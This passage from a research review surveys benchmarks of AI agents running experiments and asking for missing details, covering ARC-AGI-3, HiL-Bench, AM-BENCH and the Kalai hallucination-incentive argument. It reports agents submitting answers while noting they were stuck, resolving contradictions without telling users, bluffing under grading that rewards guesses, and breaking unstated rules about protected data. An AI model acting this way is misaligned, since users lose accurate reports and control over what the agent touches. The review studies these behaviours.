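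When they failed, Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. This comparison is rough because GPT-5.5's explanations came from a special test mode that asked for more description, not from the runs that produced its official score.

#### The rise in September

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores are from the 55 private games that ARC Prize had used in March.

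The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness, % | Provider Adapter, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
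| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Astra hardly needed extra effort when its earlier reasoning was preserved. Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness, probably because the model had to reconstruct the situation from its notes at every turn. Much of what looks like poor investigation in the 62.7% score is therefore likely poor record-keeping. That score is the fairer one to compare with March, since the earlier models also carried forward only what they had written.

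With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even after they could solve the games.

It is less clear how Astra acquired this skill. In March, the foundation warned that a developer could train a model on many artificial lookalike games, and said it believed something similar had happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it. The private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes such training harder but not impossible. If Astra was trained this way, its score would still be accurate but would be weaker evidence about environments that aren't grid games.

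### Choosing a test that tells hypotheses apart

Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried to identify which step of an investigation goes wrong. Their agents study a simulated chemical reaction in which a catalyst turns one substance into another. The agent knows the 20 candidate mechanisms, one of which is at work. In each of five rounds, it chooses the starting concentrations, then receives noisy measurements and a score for how well each mechanism fits all the data so far.

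A program fits every mechanism to the data, and the agent succeeds if the true mechanism fits best. The final score doesn't depend on the agent's own verdict and resembles final sufficiency, because it measures whether the agent's experiments produced the evidence needed.

Kuroki and colleagues compared ten models with two standard methods. One sets five experiments in advance, spread evenly over the possible conditions. The other, Bayesian optimisation, uses earlier results to estimate which conditions will leave the least uncertainty. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 beat both methods, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did about as well as the even spread.

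Bayesian optimisation was a weak baseline for the models to beat. It chose two of its five experiments before it had any results, and did worse than spreading the experiments evenly. It also relied only on the uncertainty remaining after each experiment, while the models could read the definitions of all 20 mechanisms. A more demanding program, which simulated every mechanism before choosing most of its experiments, did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models.

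#### Four steps, scored separately

Two language models graded the agents' written reasoning on four steps:

- updating beliefs to match the latest results
- identifying how the remaining mechanisms differ
- choosing an experiment that exposes the difference
- predicting what each mechanism would produce in that experiment

Nearly all the agents did well on updating, and most could say how the mechanisms differed. Their scores for choosing and predicting varied much more. In one pair of runs, both agents suspected that the catalyst had to become active before it worked, but other mechanisms were still possible. The better agent proposed running the reaction with very little starting material, because one of the rival mechanisms needs an extra molecule of it and should slow or stall. The weaker agent wanted to know whether activation could be reversed, but proposed adding the final product,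 which doesn't directly test that.

Across the ten models, success had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the score for choosing experiments and 0.74 with the score for predicting. Human chemists' grades for predicting agreed well with the AI graders'. For choosing experiments, one chemist's grades agreed strongly with the AI graders', but the other's agreement could have been due to chance. The finding that weaker models choose poor experiments is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

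Kuroki and colleagues also told nine of the models to work through all four steps explicitly. Every model's score for predicting went up, but none clearly identified more mechanisms, so a model can evidently learn to justify its experiments better without choosing better ones.

#### More experiments or better ones?

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) lets agents decide how much to experiment. The agent handles a series of cases in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity, and picks one of four responses to each, ordered from mildest to strongest. A hidden rule determines which response is best. Before each batch of cases, the agent can invent test cases and see how well every response would do. Partway through, the rule changes without notice, so that a different factor starts to matter and another factor's effect reverses.

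The score is 0 for random choices and 100 for perfect ones. The last column shows how well the agent identified what had changed.

| Model | Score | Different test cases, average | Change identified, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 88 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 10.0 |
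| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 5 | 6.3 |

The three models that experimented most also had the highest scores, but making the others experiment more didn't help. When Wang and colleagues required a minimum number of test cases before every batch, the average number of test cases rose from 34 to 54 and the average score fell by 2 points. But in Huang and colleagues' logic problems, requiring at least three questions greatly improved Qwen3-30B's results. Those problems came with a fixed set of facts to ask about, so an extra question had a fair chance of being useful, whereas an agent that has to invent its own test cases can keep inventing uninformative ones.

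Scores rose by an average of 9.4 points when the agents could look back at the cases they had already handled and their results. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can reason from good evidence but struggle to collect it. That is probably right, but they didn't measure the quality of the test cases directly. The past cases also had an advantage because they came from the same source as the upcoming cases.

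Keeping the rule constant raised the average score by 6.2 points. When the rule changed, the six stronger models immediately lost an average of 27 points and never fully recovered. In 36% of the runs where a comparison was possible, the agent gave the same description of the rule before and after the change. Agents were better at noticing that a new factor mattered than that a familiar factor's effect had reversed.

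#### Planning every query in advance

*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests a more restricted kind of investigation. It collects 322 problems from programming contests in which part of the input is hidden. In one, a program has to find the third zero in a hidden row of eight numbers by querying the sums of different stretches of the row a limited number of times.

The model writes the program in a single reply, and the program then asks the questions. This is a single-turn benchmark by the definition used here, but it still tests whether a model can design a good strategy for gathering evidence. The model has to plan for every possible result before seeing any, and can't revise the plan partway through.

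Gemini 3 Pro solved 55% of the problems on the first try and GPT-5.2 solved 54%, but they solved only 37% and 34% of the hard ones. About six in ten of their failed programs followed the rules for asking questions but gave a wrong answer. Another 10 to 12% used up their queries. Revealing the hidden data improved the results, but wrong answers were still the main problem. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in the algorithms. These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

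### Using what the experiments showed

In *Learn2Play Bench*, agents play the same game five or ten times and can use what they learned in earlier attempts. Many of the rules contradict common sense. In an office game, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work doesn't. An agent that relies on its knowledge of real offices will do badly until it pays attention to the results.

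The table shows the best score in any attempt and the average over all attempts. The highest possible score in most of the games is 100.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 |
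| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 |
| All people | 43.6 | 31.2 |

The leading agents that Li, Qiu and colleagues tested seem to learn the games better than a typical student, and about as well as the best student in each game. The average student scored far below most of the agents. Li, Qiu and colleagues emphasise that the best people beat every agent, but they picked the best of 21 to 30 students separately for each game, after seeing the scores, while each agent's figure is an average over three runs.

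The harness made a large difference here too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17 points higher in OpenAI's own Codex than in OpenCode, a general coding harness.

The records of play show some failures that better experiments wouldn't fix. In a game about assigning hotel guests to rooms, Opus 5 knew which combinations were forbidden but filled the rooms without thinking ahead and had no safe room left for a later guest. In a game about combining gems, the model concluded after a few failures that more valuable gems were impossible and kept repeating recipes it already knew.

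When a model summarizes its past attempts, it can turn a weak result into a firm rule. Under one method, Opus 5 rewrote its own instructions after each attempt. After one combination of gems failed, it wrote instructions that ruled out a whole class of combinations, including one that would have worked. For Kimi K3, keeping the full record of past attempts worked better than any of the methods that condensed it, but for Opus 5, two of the condensing methods reached higher best scores than the full record.

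In an earlier experiment by Badola and colleagues, a stronger and a weaker model shared a film recommendation task. One model asked the questions and the other made the final recommendation. The stronger model asked the questions in one arrangement and made the recommendation in the other, and the two arrangements scored 75.2% and 75.7%. Both did better than the weaker model alone and worse than the stronger model alone. In that task at least, collecting good evidence and using it well contributed about equally.

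### Writing the rules as a program

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness that makes an agent write down its theory of an environment as a program. It works in four steps:

1. The agent writes a program that takes the current screen and an action and predicts the next screen.
2. The harness runs every past action through the program and reports each wrong prediction, so that the agent can correct its theory.
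3. The agent searches inside the program for a route to the goal, or to a situation that would settle an open question. This uses no real actions.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, its ordinary coding harness, and 99.2% with Schema. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 45.4% to 86.1%. Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of Schema and ran Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games:

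| Version of Schema | Score, % |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9 |
| No check against past results | 62.3 |
| No search inside the program | 59.2 |
| Theory in ordinary prose | 58.8 |
| No stop after a wrong prediction | 52.4 |

Stopping after a wrong prediction mattered most. For example, one game has refuelling stations that work only once. Without the stop, the agent assumed it could reuse them and carried on for 42 actions after the first sign that its theory was wrong. It went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

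ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on public games as official results, because a designer who has seen the games can build a harness to suit them. To show this, it released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. This is a good reason to discount Schema's 99.2% as an absolute figure, but a weaker reason to doubt the comparison between versions, since they all played the same games.

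Schema also helped in other environments. *DiG-bench* is a set of text games in which the player has few lives and has to discover both the rules and how to win. In one, the agent tests strings of letters against a hidden rule and then has to classify new strings, losing a life for each mistake. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of the 21 public games and lost 96 lives without Schema, and won 19 and lost 34 lives with it. The difference was much smaller at maximum effort, where Astra won 19 games without Schema and 21 with it. In a large maze with 100 gems, Astra found 30 with Schema and 23 in Codex after the same number of actions, though these were single runs and the difference could be partly luck.

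Like PlanPool in the previous section, Schema works by making the agent respond to evidence it already has. The newest models may need this less. When ARC Prize gave Astra a harness for running code, Astra wrote its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it built a route finder, then added rules for combat and for moving patrols, and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened.

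### Can models investigate?

In March 2026, good evidence showed that language models couldn't work out an unfamiliar game, but by September this was no longer true. The general claim that models can't investigate is now wrong. The results also weaken the central hypothesis about single-turn benchmarks, at least for the strongest models, because part of the gap closed within six months. They would be stronger evidence against it if the improvement had come without training aimed at this kind of task, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

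The improvement is also uneven. Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, but at medium effort it won only about half of the public DiG-bench games in the basic harness. GPT-6 Sol, from the same family, scored 62 on AdaExploreBench, where the rules change. A high score on one test of investigation therefore only roughly predicts the score on another, as Huang and colleagues found with asking questions.

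Choosing experiments in real research is a more demanding test. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe, Sherburn and colleagues (2026) set out to compare AI systems with human experts on this skill, which they call experimental research taste.

Deciding which problem deserves study is a different skill, which the similarly named TASTE, from Anthropic, is meant to measure. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and tests whether a model picks the same proposal from each pair as experienced researchers. Other researchers agree with the benchmark's choices about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, reached 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

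Most of the game results come from worlds where the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. In a laboratory or a company, results are noisy, conditions change, and some mistakes are permanent. Kuroki and colleagues included noisy results in their test, and Wang and colleagues included changing conditions, but neither test had actions that could do lasting harm, and running out of lives in a game only ends the game.

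These tests also make it obvious that the model has something to find out. The ARC-AGI-3 prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but nothing explains the game, so the model has to explore. A request to fix a bug or write a report gives no such signal. The task may look fully specified to the agent even when it requires an experiment or a question.

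## Asking for missing details in coding and research work

A shop owner tells a coding agent to make delivery free on orders over £50, but doesn't say whether the £50 applies before or after a discount code. The owner means after, so a customer whose £55 basket drops to £44 with a 20% code should pay for delivery.

Suppose three agents get this request. One guesses "after" and writes the code. Another guesses "before", and the shop wrongly delivers the £44 order for free. The third asks the owner which one they mean, then writes the same program as the first.

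A typical coding benchmark would run each program on the £55 basket and check for a delivery charge. The program based on the wrong guess would fail. The programs from the agent that guessed correctly and the agent that asked would both pass, and no further test of the code could distinguish them because they are identical. The difference between these two agents would only appear with another shop owner who wants the opposite rule. The agent that asks would be right again, while the one that guesses would be wrong unless it happened to change its guess.

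### Gaps that an agent can't guess

One way round this problem is to use only gaps that are almost impossible to guess. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) did this at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* They took 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database-query tasks from the BIRD collection, and human annotators planted three to five "blockers" in each task.

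Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" gives no time limit for a quick stop. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request about "countries in the Middle East", a region whose boundary people draw differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California that names schools in the south.

Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if it passed two checks. Reference models that couldn't ask questions had to solve it no more than 5% of the time, which rules out lucky guesses. At least one model had to solve it close to 90% of the time when given all the missing details, which shows that their absence is the main difficulty.

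Agents discover many blockers only after they start work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the database request but couldn't look at the database, its questions covered 11% of the blockers, compared with 63% when it could. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the blockers.

The agent is told that a knowledgeable person is available, and it asks questions in its own words. The oracle is a language model that compares each question with the hidden list of blockers. If the question targets a blocker, the oracle returns the missing detail. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question".

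#### Penalising both silence and constant questions

The score for asking combines two percentages. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of the blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. An agent that asks only one question, which finds a blocker, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, for an Ask-F1 of 33%. An agent that finds four blockers with six questions would score 73%, and one that asks no questions would score zero.

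Ask-F1 gives every wasted question the same weight, regardless of the stakes. It therefore measures how well an agent targets its questions, but not whether each one was worth the user's time.

The table shows the results from April 2026. A model solved a task if at least one of its three attempts was correct.

| Model | Database: all details given, % | Database: must ask, % | Database: Ask-F1, % | Software: all details given, % | Software: must ask, % | Software: Ask-F1, % |
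|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 38 | 62.0 | 69 | 12 | 28.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 34 | 52.7 | 88 | 7 | 41.6 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86 | 17 | 28.7 | 64 | 2 | 37.9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87 | 5 | 18.8 | 72 | 3 | 35.7 |

The four models score almost the same on database tasks that include all the details, but their scores differ widely when they have to ask for missing ones. This is some of the clearest evidence for the central hypothesis, because a test with only complete tasks would have given no reason to prefer one model over another.

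An agent must resolve every blocker to solve a task, so the drop in pass rate can overstate how many blockers it misses. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 62% of the blockers in database tasks. If it had a 62% chance of asking about each of four blockers, it would find all four in about 15% of attempts. It would then succeed at least once in three attempts 38% of the time, which matches its actual score. The same calculation gives 34% for Gemini, also its actual score. The close match is partly luck, since blockers aren't independent and the GPT models scored higher than this method predicts. Still, a pass rate of 38% is compatible with an agent that notices well over half of the blockers.

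Elfeki and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and seldom asked questions. Gemini's questions on database tasks were often too broad. Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, like the agents that kept using a search tool after judging its results useless.

#### Progress since April

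Newer models do much better. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking, which includes models up to December 2026, with 79.7%. Claude Fable 5.2 follows with 77.3%, GPT-6 Astra has 65.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3%. Scale Labs doesn't say what these percentages measure, but their error margins match those expected for the share of 300 tasks solved. Opus 4.6 scores higher here than in the April results, so the test probably changed, and only scores within this ranking can be safely compared.

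By that comparison, the best score has doubled since Opus 4.6, and the leading models no longer fit the description of agents that rarely ask when they should. But two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol (32.3%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (35.3%), scored no better than Opus 4.6.

In October 2026, Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* listed Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% and Gemini 4 Argon at 99.2% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, which has fully specified tasks and is a newer version of the benchmark behind HiL-Bench's software tasks. They still scored far lower on HiL-Bench, at 57.0% and 62.0%. The gap of about 40 points isn't a precise measure, because the harnesses differ and half of HiL-Bench consists of database tasks, but near-perfect results on complete requests clearly didn't guarantee similar results on incomplete ones.

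### Which missing details make agents ask?

Every blocker in HiL-Bench prevents a correct result. Other omissions, such as an unstated rule about which files the agent may open, don't hinder the agent. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of omission using 48 tasks from two existing agent benchmarks.

A request's goal (what to produce), context (which inputs to use) or constraints (what is off limits) could be ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete request is for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal is for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal names the file but not what to do with it. In a scheduling task, the version with a missing constraint leaves out a ban on using protected information.

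Huang, Li and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 runs in total. Nobody replied when an agent asked a question. To estimate the effect of a reply, they replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete request. This generously assumes that a reply to one question would supply all the missing information.

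| Version of the request | Finished the task, % | Kept to the constraints, % | Did both, % | Did both if questions got answers (estimate), % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
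| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Answers would help most when the goal is missing, because agents can hardly avoid asking for it. The gain of 24 points implies that they asked in roughly a third of those runs. When the constraints were missing, the gain of 3.2 points implies that they asked in only about 4% of runs. Without the constraints, they finished the task as often as with the complete request, so nothing prompted them to ask what they weren't allowed to do.

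The score of zero in the last row is harsh, because the request didn't mention the rules the agents broke. A human contractor might have broken them too. But some of the forbidden actions involved protected profiles or login details, and a careful contractor would probably check before touching those.

The two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Luna, had the best results with complete requests but the worst average over the six incomplete versions. The order of the models stays the same in the estimates, so their worst average isn't due to asking more questions and getting no reply.

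#### The effect of the harness

How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. The standard deviation was 7.4 percentage points across the four harnesses and 3.9 across the five models. Most of the spread across harnesses comes from NullClaw, in which agents asked in 26.6% of runs on incomplete requests, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The same models can therefore ask about three times as often when the software around them changes, so a low rate of questions isn't a fixed property of a model. But because the spread comes mostly from one harness, the result doesn't show that harnesses generally matter more than models.

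Ignoring questions can also lead to the wrong ranking of the harnesses. NullClaw scored 2.3 points below Codex in the observed results, but 6.4 points above it when the estimated benefit of answers was included.

### Reports that answer a different question

Mistakes are harder to notice in research tasks than in coding tasks. A deep research agent searches for sources over many steps and writes a long report with citations, but the report can't be run like code to see if it fails.

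*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) first examined what people leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers spent two weeks using an agent that answers questions with reports, and they reworded their questions whenever a report missed the point. Of 203 reworded questions, 176 contained information that the original lacked. The new information concerned scope, such as a period or a group of patients, in 45% of these, technical terms in 37% and preferences about the answer in 33%, with some overlap.

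Wen and colleagues gave three agents benchmark questions with the same sorts of information removed, and sorted the responses by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption or showed no sign of noticing that something was missing. The table covers questions from the ResearchQA benchmark with as much removed as possible. The last two columns show how well the reports met the needs behind the original question, on a scale from 0 to 1.

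| Agent | Asked, % | Stated an assumption, % | Didn't notice, % | Score, complete question | Score, stripped question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

The share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly, so a reader who checked the sources would find nothing unusual, even though the report was about something else. In one example, the original question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

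That example also shows why "didn't notice" isn't always a mistake. Someone could sensibly ask whether the drug is good for controlling bleeding and want a general answer, but Wen and colleagues graded the report against a more specific question that the agent never saw. The scores are good evidence that the wording of a request matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that the agents should have asked about it. The proportions also depend heavily on the questions. On another set, DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu stated an assumption in about half of its responses.

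#### Searching instead of asking

An agent that notices several possible meanings may try to resolve the ambiguity with more searches. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested this with DiscoBench, which has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several steps to answer. They planted 463 ambiguities and factual errors in the steps, for instance by replacing a precise description with one that fits several works by the same author. A simulated user has a clue that identifies the right one.

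When the models got no hint that a question might be unclear, the best one, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 40.8%. On clear versions of the questions, they reached 71.4% and 81.0%. Telling the models to watch for ambiguity raised the average accuracy of ten models only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions after this hint, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

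When agents searched and then asked the user about an unclear step, they got past it 93.4% of the time. They got past it 56.5% of the time when they guessed straight away, and 51.9% when they kept searching before they guessed. The agents chose when to ask, so the last figure may be low partly because they searched longest at the hardest steps. But extra searching is unlikely to help much when the step depends on what the user had in mind.

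In DiscoBench, 40% of the questions contain three steps at which an agent can either guess or search and ask. A single guess succeeds more than half the time, but if the steps were independent, an agent that guessed every time would get through all three in only about 18% of cases, compared with about 81% for an agent that searched and asked.

When Qwen3.6-Max asked a question, it got past the step 89.5% of the time, the highest rate of any model. But it asked only about 15 questions in the whole test and finished last, with 12.3%.

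#### Telling a lucky guess from a question

*SciConvBench* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to distinguishing an agent that asks for a missing detail from one that guesses it correctly. It contains 1,142 incomplete or contradictory requests in fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations. For example, a user might ask for a simulation of flow past a cylinder without giving the Reynolds number, which determines whether the flow is smooth or breaks up into swirls. An agent that assumes a typical value could use hours of computing time simulating the wrong kind of flow.

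The model has 11 turns to question a simulated user, one question at a time, and then writes a complete specification. It doesn't run any simulation. A language model judges whether the specification is correct and reads the conversation to check whether the tested model raised each problem with the user. A correct specification counts as grounded if the tested model raised every problem, and as silent if it didn't.

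GPT-5.2 was the best of five models at finding missing information, with grounded solutions in 52.7% of cases overall but under 30% in fluid mechanics. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at finding contradictions, with 82.7%. The models had instructions to look for both, so uncertainty about whether questions were welcome doesn't explain their failures. But a case can contain up to ten problems, and a model gets credit only if it deals with all of them. All five models are also well behind the current ones.

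Silent solutions were more common for contradictions than for missing facts, probably because a model can often use physics to work out which of two conflicting statements is wrong. The most extreme result came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on contradictory equation problems, where it wrote a correct specification in 31.5% of cases and did not raise the contradiction with the user in any of them. A test that scored only the specification would have given it the same credit as a model that asked.

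### Is a question better than a draft?

Instead of asking, a capable agent could write the shop's code straight away and add a note: "I applied the £50 limit after discounts. Tell me if you want it before." The owner gets a working shop at once and has to reply only if the guess was wrong. People also find it easier to say what they want when they have something in front of them. If this works, much of the behaviour scored as failure on these benchmarks would serve users well.

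Agents that can ask questions sometimes ask unnecessary ones. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes an agent that turns an engineer's brief into the set-up for a structural design calculation. Letting the agent ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that already contained the answers. A rule that it could ask only about details it had marked as assumptions eliminated those 45 questions, but also led to three fewer correct results, because the agent didn't ask about some of the details it had marked.

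The benchmarks in this section barely test the alternative to asking, which is to state an assumption and continue. In HiL-Bench, an agent that states an assumption is graded on it before anyone can correct it. Wen and colleagues found that reports with a stated assumption usually lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed anything missing. They suggest that agents state assumptions mainly when a question is especially vague, which would explain the result. No reader corrected the assumptions in their study, although the purpose of stating an assumption is to let the reader correct it.

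The choice should depend on how much trouble a wrong guess would cause. By the earlier rule, asking is better than making a correctable guess if answering takes less time than the correction multiplied by the chance of needing one. Suppose the shop owner takes one minute to answer a question and the agent guesses wrong one time in three. The draft is then better as long as a correction takes less than three minutes. Changing one line of code and checking it might well take less, provided that the owner reads the note. If the owner misses it and customers pay the wrong amount for a month, asking would have been better.

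Misunderstandings take more work to correct in long tasks. Someone who finds out from a finished research report that the agent misunderstood has to read the report, work out what went wrong and start again. In software, *CONTRA* (2026) points out that later work may build on an unnoticed assumption, so correcting it takes more work as time passes. Revising a draft also can't undo harm the agent causes by acting on a guess, such as opening a confidential file.

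An agent can state an assumption only if it knows it has made one. When Wen and colleagues removed details from ResearchQA questions, agents showed no sign of noticing in 74 to 93% of responses, so readers usually had no stated assumption to correct. Agents need to notice that details are missing before it matters much whether they ask about them or deliver a draft.

#### What a coding agent does in practice

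The best field evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. Some of its figures support drafting without asking first. The median turn, measured from when Claude starts work until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, so a wrong guess usually wasted little time before the user could see it. In a separate sample of actions through Anthropic's API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But by January 2026, one in a thousand Claude Code turns ran for more than 45 minutes.

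In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic describes the rates in its text but doesn't give the numbers. A blog post by the software company Cosmic reports that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and the person interrupted in 7.1%. These figures are second-hand but fit Anthropic's description.

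This pattern is roughly what the rule recommends, since a wrong guess tends to do more harm in a complex task. But complex tasks probably also have more missing details, so the pattern doesn't prove good judgement. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect how often it stops. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

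When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) and to get a password or other access (12%). Offering a choice is a compromise between asking a question and writing a draft, because the agent has done some of the thinking and the user only has to pick. The instructions in *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test in which an agent plays a freelance programmer with a simulated client, also encourage offering choices.

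The most common reason people interrupted Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct something. Some of these interruptions must have been about mistakes that no question would have prevented, but others supplied facts that Claude could have asked for before it started.

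## Whether scoring and training reward ending a conversation early

Many of the agents in the previous sections could have asked a question and didn't. A common explanation is that developers have trained them, without meaning to, to answer straight away. The argument has three steps:

1. A test that grades a single reply gives no credit for a question, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average.
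2. Developers choose and train models using such scores, or using ratings of single replies.
3. As a result, models answer too early when they talk to real users.

The blog post *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* presents most of this chain as fact and calls the resulting models "overeager". But a test can favour guessing even if no developer trains a model on it, and a model can answer early for reasons unrelated to rewards, so each step needs its own evidence.

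### What a question earns on a test

In the earlier swimming-pool example, a chatbot has to give the price of a swim, which is equally likely to be £4 (the weekday price) or £6 (the weekend price). The table shows the average score for four possible replies under three ways of grading. A right answer always earns 1 point.

| How the test scores the chatbot | Guess a price | "I don't know" | "Weekday or weekend?" | "Morning or afternoon?" |
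|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, no penalty for a wrong answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One reply, a wrong answer loses 3 points | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The user replies, and a question costs 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

In the first row, guessing is the only reply that can score any points. Even with a hundred equally likely prices, guessing would still be the best reply, because it would have a 1% chance of scoring and any other reply would have none.

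In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about models that invent facts. They prove that if a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, answering "I don't know" never gives a model the highest expected score. They compare this to an exam where a blank answer earns nothing, so students bluff. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

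Their argument extends to clarifying questions, which also lack the final answer that a grader checks for. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, explicitly includes requests for clarification among the replies that earn no credit.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. If t is this threshold and p is the chance that the answer is right, a penalty of t / (1 − t) gives an expected score of

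p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, as in the second row of the table.

This remedy would discourage guessing, but it wouldn't encourage useful questions. With the penalty, "Weekday or weekend?" still scores zero, the same as "I don't know" and the pointless question about the time of day. The useful question scores higher only in the third row, where the user replies and the chatbot can use the reply. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in the 2025 version, where their definition of an error doesn't cover cases in which the right answer depends on something the user hasn't said, as when someone asks about phones and means landlines.

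Giving a question a score of zero is sometimes fair. Most benchmark problems include all the information needed to solve them, so a model that asks whether Jay takes breaks from making snowballs deserves no credit. But if a model is trained only on such problems, its training includes no cases where asking a question helps. If single-turn tests do harm, the lack of these cases may therefore matter as much as the grading rule.

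### Do developers choose models by these scores?

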